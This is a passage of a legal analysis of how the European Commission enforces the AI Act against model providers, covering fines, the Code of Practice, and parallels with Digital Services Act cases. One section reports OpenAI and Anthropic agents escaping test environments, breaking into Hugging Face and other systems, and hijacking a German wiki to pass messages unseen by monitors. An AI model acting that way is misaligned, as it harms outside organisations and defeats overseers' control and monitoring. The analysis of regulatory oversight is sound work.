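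Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it. Attempts to enforce payment restart this period, and there is no ten-year maximum. National authorities can enforce the Commission's fines within the EU, but collecting from a foreign company with no European assets would be much harder. Restricting such a company's model is a stronger threat than fining it.

### Whether the Commission can impose daily penalties

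Periodic penalty payments build up for each day a company fails to comply. Article 101 mentions them when it lists the factors that determine the amount of a penalty, and the procedural regulation mentions them in its rules on limitation periods. But neither specifies when the Commission may impose them on a model provider, how high they may be or what procedure applies. Uuk pointed out this gap in April 2026 and asked the Commission to fill it.

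The Commission probably could not have provided for daily penalties in the procedural regulation, because a penalty needs a clear basis in the law itself and Article 101 lets the Commission impose only fines. The AI Omnibus did not add this power either, so under the current text the Commission cannot impose daily penalties on model providers.

The omission makes it easier for a provider to delay. At the maximum rate for AI systems, 5% of average daily turnover, a company with a turnover of €20 billion would owe about €2.7 million a day, and the total would pass the €600 million maximum for a one-off fine after 219 days. A company that refused to let the Commission test its model would face no comparable daily penalty. It might delay until it had replaced the model, then argue for a lower fine because it had since cooperated.

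The Commission could issue a new request and threaten a new fine if the provider refused again. This would be slow, because each fine would need its own preliminary findings and at least 21 days for a reply. Restricting the model until the provider gave access would put more pressure on the provider, but the Commission would have to show that the restriction was proportionate.

### Fairness and speed

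The law firm CMS described the rights of defence in the draft as "tightly structured", which is still a fair description. The Commission may spend years building a case and then give the company three weeks to answer it, without an oral hearing and without letting the company's engineers see some of the evidence. The longer minimum deadline, full access for outside advisers and unlimited judicial review partly make up for these limits. The restriction on engineers is the most serious remaining weakness, because disputes over models will often depend on technical details that an outside expert cannot judge alone.

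Supporters of stricter enforcement, by contrast, worry that it will be too slow. Uuk expects investigations into complex models to be time-consuming and doubts that one-off fines will make companies comply promptly. The Commission has no deadline other than the limitation period, while companies often replace their models within months. Litigation can add many more years. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in a competition case in 2009, and the courts did not finally rule in Intel's favour on that fine until 2024.

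Both criticisms are largely right, but giving the company less time to reply does little to speed up a case. If an investigation lasts two years, giving the provider eight weeks to respond instead of three adds less than 5% to its length. The Commission could save far more time by hiring more technical staff to analyse evidence. Generous deadlines in the first cases would also reduce the risk of a court annulling a fine because the company had not had a proper chance to defend itself.

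## How signing the Code of Practice changes supervision

Signing the Code of Practice changes what the AI Office checks first, how much the Office already knows about the provider, and possibly the size of a fine. The provider's obligations under the AI Act and the Commission's powers over the provider remain the same.

### What the Code's approval means

The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters explain how any provider can meet Article 53. The safety and security chapter covers Article 55, so it matters mainly to developers of systemic-risk models. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Code creates no binding obligations and that its stated purpose is to help providers meet existing ones.

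According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is adequate for demonstrating compliance. They assessed only the Code itself, so the Commission can still find that a signatory did not do what it promised, or that its measures were not enough for a particular model.

A harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would protect providers better than the Code does. EU law presumes that a provider following such a standard complies with the obligations the standard covers, so the Commission would have to prove otherwise. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) calls the Code a temporary tool until these standards exist.

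Companies can sign or withdraw at any time. The AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years, and signatories will then have to decide whether to sign the new version.

### Who has signed and who has not

Euronews reported 26 signatories on 1 August 2025. The European Commission listed 28 companies that had signed the whole Code by April 2026, but 21 by September. The large developers all stayed, while eight little-known companies, including Lawise and Virtuo Turing, had disappeared from the list and AI Studio Delta had joined. The Commission's page does not explain the departures. Some of these firms may have withdrawn, or may never have been providers of general-purpose models.

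| Position in September 2026 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, cited "legal uncertainties" and measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", ITPro reported. Meta has since accepted the separate code on labelling AI-generated content, according to *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (De Biase, 2026). Meta therefore seems to object to the contents of this Code rather than to voluntary codes in general.

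xAI said in July 2025 that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Code harmful to innovation and its copyright rules an overreach. It has to show by other means that it meets the obligations on transparency and copyright.

DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers, are also missing from the list. The Commission publishes signatures only with the signatory's agreement, so a developer that isn't listed may still have signed.

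### The two routes in the Commission's guidelines

The European Commission set out in its guidelines how it would treat the two groups:

| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| How it shows compliance | By following the Code | By showing that its own measures are adequate, for instance in a gap analysis that compares them with the Code |
| What the Commission concentrates on | Whether the company keeps to the Code | Whether the company's own measures satisfy the Act |
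| Requests for information and access | "Increased trust" from the Commission | Possibly more requests, typically in more detail, throughout the model's life |
| Fines | Commitments it has carried out may reduce a fine | No equivalent credit |

The Commission expects to send non-signatories more requests because it will know less about how they comply. For example, it expects to need more information about changes they make to a model after release. The Commission also promised signatories greater predictability and less administrative work in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025).

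These promises are policy, not law, but they have some legal weight. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission cannot depart from its own published guidelines in an individual case without giving good reasons. A signatory could cite that judgment if the Commission ignored the Code when assessing its compliance. Using it to challenge a particular information request would be much harder, because the Commission never promised signatories a maximum number of requests.

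The guidelines and the Act differ slightly on fines. Article 101 requires the Commission to take account of commitments "made" in a code, whereas in the guidelines the Commission says it "may" count commitments that a company has "implemented". The Act does not let the Commission disregard a signatory's commitments altogether, though it makes sense to count only commitments that were implemented, because a company should not get a lower fine for a promise it did not keep.

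A company that follows the Code without signing it has made no commitment, so it cannot claim this credit. It could still argue that its precautions made the infringement less serious, or that they show it was not negligent.

### One safety report, two routes

Signing the Code most clearly changes how a provider reports on a new model's safety. Suppose the provider of a new model, Cedar, has signed the safety chapter. It sends the AI Office two documents through EU SEND, the Commission's secure platform. Its Safety and Security Framework describes how the company manages systemic risks in general, and its Model Report covers Cedar itself.

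The Model Report is due by the time Cedar goes on the market. The Code allows a delay of up to 15 working days if the Office believes the provider is acting in good faith and the provider sends an interim report. In the full report, the provider must explain why it considers Cedar's risks acceptable and describe its tests. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

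These samples could reveal a problem early. In the earlier example, Cedar refused to attempt 24 of 60 hacking tasks, and its provider counted the refusals as failures. If the provider picked five of the 60 attempts at random, the chance of including at least one refusal would be about 93%:

1 − (36/60 × 35/59 × 34/58 × 33/57 × 32/56) ≈ 0.93

The Office would probably see that the testers had left Cedar's safeguards on, and could ask about it without first using a formal power.

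An upper-tier provider that has not signed the Code still has all the duties of that tier, but the Act does not require it to send a safety report on the day of release. The Commission expects it to report how it intends to comply, also through EU SEND, and suggests a gap analysis.

In that analysis, the provider might explain that it used a separate internal team instead of the outside evaluators the Code calls for, and why it considers the team's work just as reliable. It might describe the hacking tests in a paragraph and attach no samples. The Office would then have to send an information request, wait for the reply and perhaps ask again. The Office might discover the refusals months after Cedar's release, when the provider was already preparing a successor.

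The Commission may be unable to fine a company for a misleading Model Report that it never formally requested, just as it may be unable to fine one for misleading statements in a structured dialogue. If a signatory's report is important to a case, the Commission would therefore be wise to formally request the underlying information as well.

### Breaking the Code but not the Act

Article 101 allows fines for infringing the Act, but a breach of the Code is not automatically an infringement. For example, a signatory could breach Commitment 8 of the safety chapter without infringing the Act. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), this commitment requires signatories to assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Assurance normally means an independent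 check on whether the company's risk management works, such as an internal audit.

Suppose that Cedar's provider has signed the Code but gives nobody responsibility for assurance. The provider has broken its commitment under the Code, but Article 55 does not specify how a company must divide responsibilities. To fine the provider, the Commission would have to show that it had also broken the Act, for example because its risk assessment ignored cyberattacks and nobody noticed.

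If the risk assessment was sound, the consequences would be milder. The provider could no longer rely on this part of the Code to demonstrate compliance, and would have to explain why its own arrangement was adequate. The Office would have reason to ask more questions about the provider's other commitments. In a later case, the provider would have a weaker claim to a reduced fine.

Other commitments, such as the deadlines for incident reports, are harder to separate from the law because they put numbers on the Act's general terms. A signatory that reports a cyberattack after eight days instead of five has broken the Code, but it could still argue that the delay was not "undue" under the Act. That argument would be harder to make because the signatory had accepted five days as achievable when it signed.

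In its questions and answers on the Code, the European Commission also said it would not necessarily treat a company as having broken its commitments if it did not implement all of them immediately after signing. It would assume good faith and help the company adhere to the Code. A recent signatory might still benefit from this, but a company that signed in July 2025 has had well over a year to prepare.

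A signatory suspected of infringing the Act could withdraw from the Code, but it would still be liable for any earlier infringement. It would also have to demonstrate compliance by other means from then on, probably while the Office was already investigating it.

### The signatories' taskforce

Signatories can join a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code consistently. Most have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance with General-Purpose AI*.

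The taskforce held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026, two weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes three main subjects:

- **Monitoring after release.** The Office explained how data on the way people use a model can reveal risks that tests before release missed.
- **Marginal-risk clauses.** These clauses in a company's safety framework cover cases where it might go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe one. The Office said companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.
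- **Web crawlers.** Signatories must help rights holders find out which programs collect training data from websites, and whether these follow the instructions in robots.txt, a file in which a website tells crawlers what they may visit.

The discussion of marginal-risk clauses shows why taskforce membership is useful. A company can learn that the Office dislikes a clause and rewrite it before it causes a dispute, or try to persuade the Office to read the Code differently. Meta, which has not signed, does not take part in these discussions, although the Office may apply the same reasoning when it assesses Meta's measures. The Office may also find it harder to penalise a practice that it discussed with the taskforce without objecting.

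### Treatment of the two groups since August 2026

There is little public evidence that the Commission has treated signatories and non-signatories differently. When Virkkunen explained to Euractiv how the Commission had chosen the recipients of its August requests, she did not cite whether a company had signed as a factor. However, signatories had probably been in closer dialogue with the Office beforehand, so the choice may still have favoured them.

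The September list has only 22 names, including xAI, so at least nine of the more than 30 companies that received copyright questions were not on it. This fits the Commission's plan to question non-signatories more, but it could also be because more of them had failed to publish the summary. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without the recipients' names.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the whole Code, yet the Commission has questioned them about safety incidents, as Uuk reported in November. Signing therefore does not protect a company from an inquiry after a safety incident.

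### Whether the Code is still voluntary

Christoph argues that if the AI Office visibly treats signatories better, other companies will have a reason to sign. Meta would then have to choose between signing the Code and facing heavier scrutiny. The strongest justification for treating signatories differently is that the Office has few technical staff, so it has good reason to spend more of their time on companies it knows less about. A signatory has already told the Office what it will do and when, while a non-signatory may have designed its own system, which takes longer to understand.

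However, the Commission cannot send Meta extra questions simply to make it sign, because an information request must be necessary for assessing compliance. If Meta supplied everything a signatory would put in a Model Report, the Commission would need another reason to ask for more.

The objection that the Code has become binding in practice is also partly right. A gap analysis compares a company's measures with the Code, even if the company rejected it. According to Mätzler, the Office expects providers to sign the Code or comply "with its three chapters another way", but legally a non-signatory has to comply with the Act, not with the chapters. If the Office treats every departure from the Code as a deficiency, the right to choose another method has little practical effect.

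The European Commission's October report on Commitment 8 strengthens this objection. It interprets the Code as lawyers interpret legislation, by the ordinary meaning, context and purpose of the words, and includes a detailed checklist. This helps signatories understand what they agreed to. But a cautious non-signatory may follow the checklist too, because that is easier than convincing the Office that a different structure works.

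The AI Omnibus strengthened the legal case against treating the Code as binding by removing the Commission's power to approve a code through a binding act. Using supervision to impose the Code's measures on non-signatories would now be hard to defend.

The Code therefore puts pressure on every provider, but it does not yet bind those that refused to sign. A non-signatory can still defend its own methods, and a court would judge them against the Act. The main open question is whether the Commission will accept a method that differs from the Code but controls the risk equally well. xAI could be a useful comparison because the Commission supervises it as a signatory on safety and a non-signatory on copyright and transparency.

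## The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that broke into outside systems

In spring and summer 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into computer systems outside the two companies. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks on its own using software tools. The Commission has since questioned both companies, and in early December it was reportedly preparing formal proceedings. The legal dispute centres on the research exemption, because the best-known break-ins happened during tests.

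### The incidents

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was measuring their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to International Security Journal's *OpenAI and Hugging Face detail AI-driven security incident*. OpenAI, quoted by DW, said the models got out of a test environment with limited internet access "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". They stole no customer data, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the incident.

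Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said the company strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI took a week to discover that an agent had escaped, according to a Reuters report cited in AI Founders' *Brusel jde po OpenAI a Anthropicu* (2026). Küsters puts the delay at about two months, but is probably counting from an earlier point, when the models began sharing information with each other inside OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's monitoring missed this sharing, and staff found it only because of an unrelated outage.

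Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The tests were meant to be cut off from the internet, but Irregular, a company that ran them with Anthropic, had misconfigured them. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 past evaluation runs and found six that had gone wrong, AI Founders reports.

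A third case happened in the spring but became public only in September. OpenAI agents that had permission only to read a disused German wiki took it over and used it to pass messages to each other. They wrote about 18,000 posts in two months. Outside researchers found the posts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Nobody has shown that the posts caused measurable harm.

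MLex reports that Meta's models were also involved in hacking incidents, but the proceedings the Commission is reportedly preparing concern only OpenAI and Anthropic.

### From briefings to information requests

Foo reports that Commission officials confirmed on 31 July that both companies had briefed them. The officials added that the companies would send more information and that the Commission might follow up more formally. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. That suggests a more formal step than a briefing, but it does not show that OpenAI accepted a legal duty to report, because a company unsure whether the duty applies has good reason to file anyway.

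OpenAI also filed an incident report about the wiki. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed this in September and said "we have seen many losses of control recently", according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). Regnier would not say when the report arrived. The date matters because OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before the company confirmed the incident on 5 September.

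In an October interview, Henna Virkkunen said that the Commission had required information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, quoted by Constantin, she listed the same subjects as the August questions on safety.

It is unclear whether these requests were separate from the general round in August. Stanciuc dates them to October and reports that the Commission asked about the breaches and any effects on organisations in the EU. But the August requests covered the same subjects, so the Commission may have just named two of the companies it had already written to.

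The further questions reported in November were certainly about the incidents. Uuk reports that the Commission asked how many there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If that is true, a company's earlier assurances about its monitoring may no longer hold for its newest models.

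AI Founders, citing a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says the Commission asked again because the first replies lacked details of the incidents. The last replies arrived on 24 November. Regnier said the Office would assess them carefully, but declined to say how many incidents each company had reported.

### The reported move to formal proceedings

Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported on 4 December that proceedings against both companies could open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc's account of the report, these people said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

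The Commission has confirmed on the record only that it sent the requests and is assessing the replies. It has not said that it intends to open proceedings, or which provisions it thinks the companies may have infringed. AI Founders wrote on 8 December that there had still been no official announcement.

### What the companies say

Neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's request for comment. OpenAI had earlier called the wiki incident a case of misalignment, meaning that the agents behaved in a way the company had not intended. It also said, according to PYMNTS, that the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour during training, evaluation or deployment, and promised to publish a disclosure framework.

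OpenAI's argument has some merit in the wiki case, because the Code of Practice sets no clear deadline for reporting misbehaviour that causes no harm. It is much weaker in the Hugging Face case, because the Code does set a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

OpenAI has also said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model that it never released. This is probably the fact that helps OpenAI most under the AI Act.

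Both companies have changed their practices. OpenAI paused the development and testing of its advanced models for two weeks and tightened its security and monitoring, according to OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), which is also AI-generated. Anthropic disconnected all its internal evaluations from the internet, according to a report in The Verge cited by AI Founders. It resumed outside cybersecurity testing with additional safeguards. The Commission could ask why the companies had not taken these precautions earlier, but adopting better precautions after an accident does not prove that the earlier ones were unlawful, since the risk may have been harder to foresee at the time.

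### What the research exemption covers

Under Article 2(8), the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or models before they are placed on the market or put into service. Such activity must still comply with other applicable EU law, and the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) set out two views on whether the AI Act applies to such incidents. "The AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity," said Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes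 and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Scannell's statement is too broad, because the exemption covers only testing done before a model is on the market. The Hugging Face incident involved both a released and an unreleased model, so each argument has to be considered for both.

#### The wording of the exemption

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's argument that OpenAI had duties for GPT-5.6 Sol depends on timing. If the model was already on sale when OpenAI ran the test, the test did not take place "prior to" its being placed on the market, and the exemption does not apply. The exemption's wording depends on whether the tested model was already on the market, so it would not help OpenAI much to reply that it ran the test to develop future models.

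OpenAI would have a better reply if it had tested a version of Sol without the usual safeguards. The case would then raise the same dispute as Cedar's helpful-only version.

The wording favours OpenAI on the unreleased model. Anthropic's case depends on the same question, and the answer could differ between its six runs, according to which Claude model each run used and whether that model was on sale in the EU that day.

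#### The effect on outsiders

The exemption ends when a company places a model on the market or puts it into service, not when the model causes harm. An accidental attack on Hugging Face is not a commercial supply of the model, and Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent had been put into service. The Commission official's argument about escape is still appealing, because the exemption is based on the assumption that tests stay contained, and this incident affected some of Hugging Face's EU customers.

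The sentence on real-world testing does not solve the problem either. Article 3 defines such testing as trying out an AI system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory or simulated environment. That definition describes a deliberate trial in the outside world, but OpenAI meant its test to stay inside a closed environment.

The escape argument therefore seems weak for the unreleased model, and the Commission does not need it for Sol if Sol was already on sale. The harm to outsiders would still affect how serious an infringement was.

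#### The duty to assess risks from development

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's "development". Under Recital 115, they should also report a serious incident caused by "the development or use of the model". The Commission can argue that these references to development would mean little if the Act did not apply before a model's release.

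This argument applies well to Sol. Its provider had to consider risks during the model's development as well as its use, and an agent breaking out of a test is a clear case of loss of control.

The argument is less convincing for a model that never reaches the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research before release, so Article 55 may not cover such a model. The word "development" in Article 55 would still have a purpose, because it could refer to flaws that arise in training and remain in the released model, or to further training after release. If OpenAI later put the model on the market, its risk assessment would have to address the break-in, but the break-in would not retroactively become an infringement.

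#### The Code of Practice

Both companies have signed the Code's safety chapter, which covers a model's whole lifecycle, including development before release. The Commission can therefore ask why they did not apply the chapter's precautions to these tests. But the Code cannot extend the Act to activities that Article 2(8) excludes, so the Commission could not fine them for breaking the chapter's commitments on an exempt model.

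#### The break-in as evidence about released models

The Commission could avoid much of the dispute by treating the incident as evidence of how OpenAI manages the models it sells. If the same staff, monitoring and risk framework cover both released and unreleased models, and that framework did not account for an agent escaping from a test, OpenAI may also have assessed its released models badly. The alleged infringement would concern a product on the EU market, so the exemption in Article 2(8) would not apply.

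This is probably the best version of the theory that Bloomberg's sources described. Even if the Commission showed that OpenAI's laboratory was careless, it would still have to connect the failure to a particular released model.

### Incidents from before August

The break-ins all happened before 2 August 2026. Even if the Act covered the tests, the companies could argue, like Birch's provider, that no fine applied at the time. The Commission's safest case would therefore concern failures that continued after that date, such as not updating a risk assessment or not reporting an incident.

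This may explain why the Commission asked in November how the companies had changed their practices. If OpenAI had corrected its risk assessment during its two-week pause but Anthropic had left a known weakness in place until October, the Commission would have a stronger case against Anthropic than against OpenAI, even though OpenAI's incident was better known.

The wiki incident could also matter more than its lack of harm suggests. If OpenAI had a duty to report it and did so only in late August or September, the delay continued into the period when the Commission could impose fines. OpenAI seems to have notified the Commission of the Hugging Face break-in in July, so any delay in reporting that incident probably ended before the period began.

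According to The Next Web, neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said publicly whether the agents on the wiki ran on a released model. The research exemption would be harder to invoke if the agents were doing ordinary work inside OpenAI rather than taking part in a test, and the Commission does not accept an exception for purely internal use of systemic-risk models.

### The breaches the Commission could allege

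| Possible breach | Evidence needed | Power that could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to assess or reduce systemic risk | Risk assessments from before and after the incidents; internal warnings; proof that the failure affected a released model | Information request; an evaluation for the model's present abilities and safeguards |
| Late or missing incident report | When staff learned of the incident, when the company reported it, and what harm it caused | Information request |
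| Inadequate cybersecurity | Network settings, access rules and security logs | Information request; access to infrastructure during an evaluation |
| Incomplete or misleading reply | The exact question, the reply, and records that contradict it | A further information request |

Inadequate risk assessment is the breach closest to what Bloomberg's sources described. Documents written before the tests would be the most useful evidence. If OpenAI's staff warned that an agent might escape and managers ignored them, the Commission could show negligence fairly easily. The escape alone would not prove a breach if OpenAI had assessed the risk carefully and chosen reasonable precautions that failed.

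The company might also argue that the software around the model is to blame, since Chapter V regulates models and an agent is a model combined with tools. Virkkunen said in June that the Act already covers agents, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026), but the European Commission had earlier called its regulatory thinking on them "only preliminary". The company's argument is not very strong, because a model's ability to use tools is part of what makes it risky.

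The duty to report an incident applies only if the incident was serious. Article 3 defines a serious incident by its results, which include serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights. A break-in in which no customer data was stolen may not qualify unless the damage and the cost of repair amount to serious harm to property. Hugging Face would have the best evidence of such harm, but the Commission could only ask the company to provide it voluntarily.

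The **cybersecurity** duty in Article 55 is not an obvious fit, because it requires providers to protect their models, and here the agents broke out and attacked outside systems. The Commission could argue that adequate protection includes keeping a model inside its test environment, but the duty to mitigate systemic risk covers that failure more directly. For Anthropic, the Commission would also need to establish how responsibility was divided between the company and Irregular.

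An evaluation could show whether a current model still escapes from a realistic test environment, but not what happened in July.

An incomplete reply would be the easiest breach to separate from the dispute over the research exemption. The companies replied after the Commission's powers took effect, and the Commission can reasonably ask which models took part in a test so that it can decide whether the exemption applies. If the first request asked for a list of incidents and a company left some out, the Commission could seek a fine for the omission without first proving that the exemption doesn't cover the tests. If the request asked only how the company secures and monitors its models, a reply that didn't describe the incidents may have been complete, even if it was unhelpful.

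## What enforcement of the Digital Services Act shows

The Commission began enforcing the DSA against the largest platforms in August 2023, three years before it could enforce the AI Act's rules on models. Christoph calls DSA enforcement the closest precedent for how the AI Office might use its powers. DG CONNECT, the department that contains the AI Office, also handles DSA cases. It supervises the platforms directly and uses similar tools: information requests, preliminary findings, binding commitments and fines. The companies are also similar. Peers (2026) lists American companies such as Meta, X and Google, and Chinese companies such as TikTok and Temu.

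OpenAI is now subject to both the AI Act and the DSA. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine with 159 million monthly users in the EU, according to its list of designated services. The DSA's stricter duties normally start four months after designation, so they should apply to ChatGPT from around the end of December.

### How long the cases have taken

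The dates below come from the European Commission's list and its later announcements about Meta. Months are counted from the opening of proceedings and rounded. Some investigations appear more than once because the Commission split them by subject.

| Case | Opened | Months to preliminary findings | Months to decision | Outcome by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, transparency | December 2023 | 7 | 24 | €120 million fine |
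| TikTok, advertising database | February 2024 | 15 | 22 | Binding commitments |
| TikTok, "For You" feed | February 2024 | 33 | – | Undecided |
| AliExpress, illegal products | March 2024 | 15 | 28 | €550 million fine |
| AliExpress, other concerns | March 2024 | None issued | 15 | Binding commitments |
| TikTok Lite | April 2024 | None issued | 3 | Binding commitments |
| Meta, reporting and appeals | April 2024 | 18 | 31 | Binding commitments |
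| Meta, scam adverts | April 2024 | 31 | – | Undecided |
| Meta, addictive design | May 2024 | 26 | – | Undecided |
| Temu, illegal products | October 2024 | 9 | 19 | €200 million fine |
| X, Grok | January 2026 | – | – | Under investigation |

By 6 November 2026 the Commission had opened 16 sets of proceedings under the DSA and fined three companies a total of €870 million. The quickest fine took 19 months.

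The Temu case is probably the most useful model for a case under Article 55 of the AI Act, because it was about a poor risk assessment. Temu relied on general information about online shopping rather than specific evidence about its own service, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). A model provider could make the same mistake by describing the risks of language models in general without testing its own model.

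### The case against X

The Commission sent X its first information request in October 2023 and opened proceedings two months later. It suspected failures in content moderation as well as transparency, but its preliminary findings of July 2024 covered only three transparency problems. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million for them. This was the first decision that a company had broken the DSA, according to Chan's Associated Press report, *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros*.

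The first breach concerned X's blue checkmark. Anyone could buy "verified" status without X meaningfully checking who was behind the account, according to EU Reporter's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission also found that X's public database of adverts was not transparent enough and that X had failed to give researchers access to public data. It has not yet published findings on the suspected failures in content moderation, nearly three years after opening the case.

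Two X companies, their parent X.AI Holdings, and Elon Musk personally brought three separate court cases against the decision on 16 February 2026, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) sets out the arguments of X.AI Holdings. Several of them would be just as useful to an AI company:

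- The Commission wrongly treated everyone linked to X through ownership as the "provider" of the platform.
- It relied on evidence it had not disclosed and refused full access to the file.
- It ignored the novelty of the alleged infringement when setting the fine.

The first argument matters most for the AI Act, because the General Court's ruling on it could help decide whether the Commission can count a whole group's turnover when it fines a model provider. The first companies fined under the AI Act could also make the last argument, since nobody has yet established what counts as an adequate risk assessment for a model.

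In September the US Justice Department applied to support X in court, and the Commission replied that it had "a lot of evidence" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). No judgment had been reported by early December. Such cases often take years, so the Commission may have to decide its first AI Act cases without knowing whether its approach to X was lawful.

X still has to fix the problems while the case is pending. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for the advertising database and researchers' access after clarifying several points, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, had found the overall plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to audit the changes. X has until about mid-January 2027, 37 months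 after the case began, to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. The AI Board's opinions are not binding either, so the Commission could overrule national governments on an AI model in the same way.

### Why the Commission investigated Grok under platform law

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Commission opened its investigation on 26 January 2026.

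The Commission's most obvious reason for using the DSA is that it could not yet fine model providers or order changes to their models. The AI Act also had no specific ban on AI tools that undress people in images. The EU has since added one, but it took effect only in early December 2026.

The DSA might have been the better choice even if the AI Act's powers had been in force. Much of the harm came from X building Grok into a social network, where users could publish the images immediately. The DSA requires a platform to assess and reduce risks from its whole service, including the spread of illegal content. The AI Act's rules on systemic risk focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and the Commission would have had to argue that these images belonged in the same category.

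The DSA case depends partly on whether Grok belongs to X's service. None of the three annual risk reports X had published assessed Grok. Vergnolle concluded from the legal and technical links between the two that Grok is either part of X or a "related system", so X should have assessed it. This argument seems convincing for the version of Grok inside X, but it is harder to apply to a separate app that people can use without opening X. The Commission has not yet settled the question.

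X's reports also classified child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". That classification might be easier to challenge than the omission of Grok, because X acknowledged the risk and assessed it itself. Still, the Commission's list showed no preliminary findings on Grok by early November, more than nine months after the investigation opened.

The AI Office can now also supervise Grok as an AI system built on its developer's own model. If similar images spread today, the Commission could investigate X under the DSA, the chatbot under the AI Act's rules for systems, and the model under Chapter V. It would have to decide which case to pursue first, and its teams would need to share evidence to avoid asking the same company for the same documents.

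### How the two laws compare

The right-hand column covers only the Commission's powers over models, not its powers over AI systems.

| Subject | DSA, for the largest platforms | AI Act, for models |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Can enter premises, examine records and demand explanations | No power |
| Interviews | Can interview people who agree to it | No express power |
| Access to technology | Databases and algorithms | The model, including source code |
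| Interim measures | Expressly allowed in urgent cases | Only in the procedural regulation; legality disputed |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | 3%, or €15 million if higher |
| Maximum fine for false information | 1% | Same as for other breaches |
| Daily penalties | Up to 5% of average daily income or turnover | No power |
| Commitments | Can cover any suspected breach; breaking them can lead to a fine | Only for systemic risk; no express fine for breaking them |
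| Supervisory fee | Up to 0.05% of worldwide annual net income | None |
| Independent audit | Every year, at the platform's expense | No general duty |
| Researchers' access to data | Public data, and internal data for approved researchers | No right |

It may not matter much that the AI Act limits fines on providers of general-purpose models to 3% of annual worldwide turnover (or €15 million, if higher), while the Digital Services Act allows up to 6%. Temu's parent company, PDD Holdings, had revenue of about €50 billion in 2024, so a fine of €200 million was about 0.4% of it. The Commission could have imposed the same fine under a 3% limit. The limit would matter more for a company that repeatedly broke the rules or caused very serious harm.

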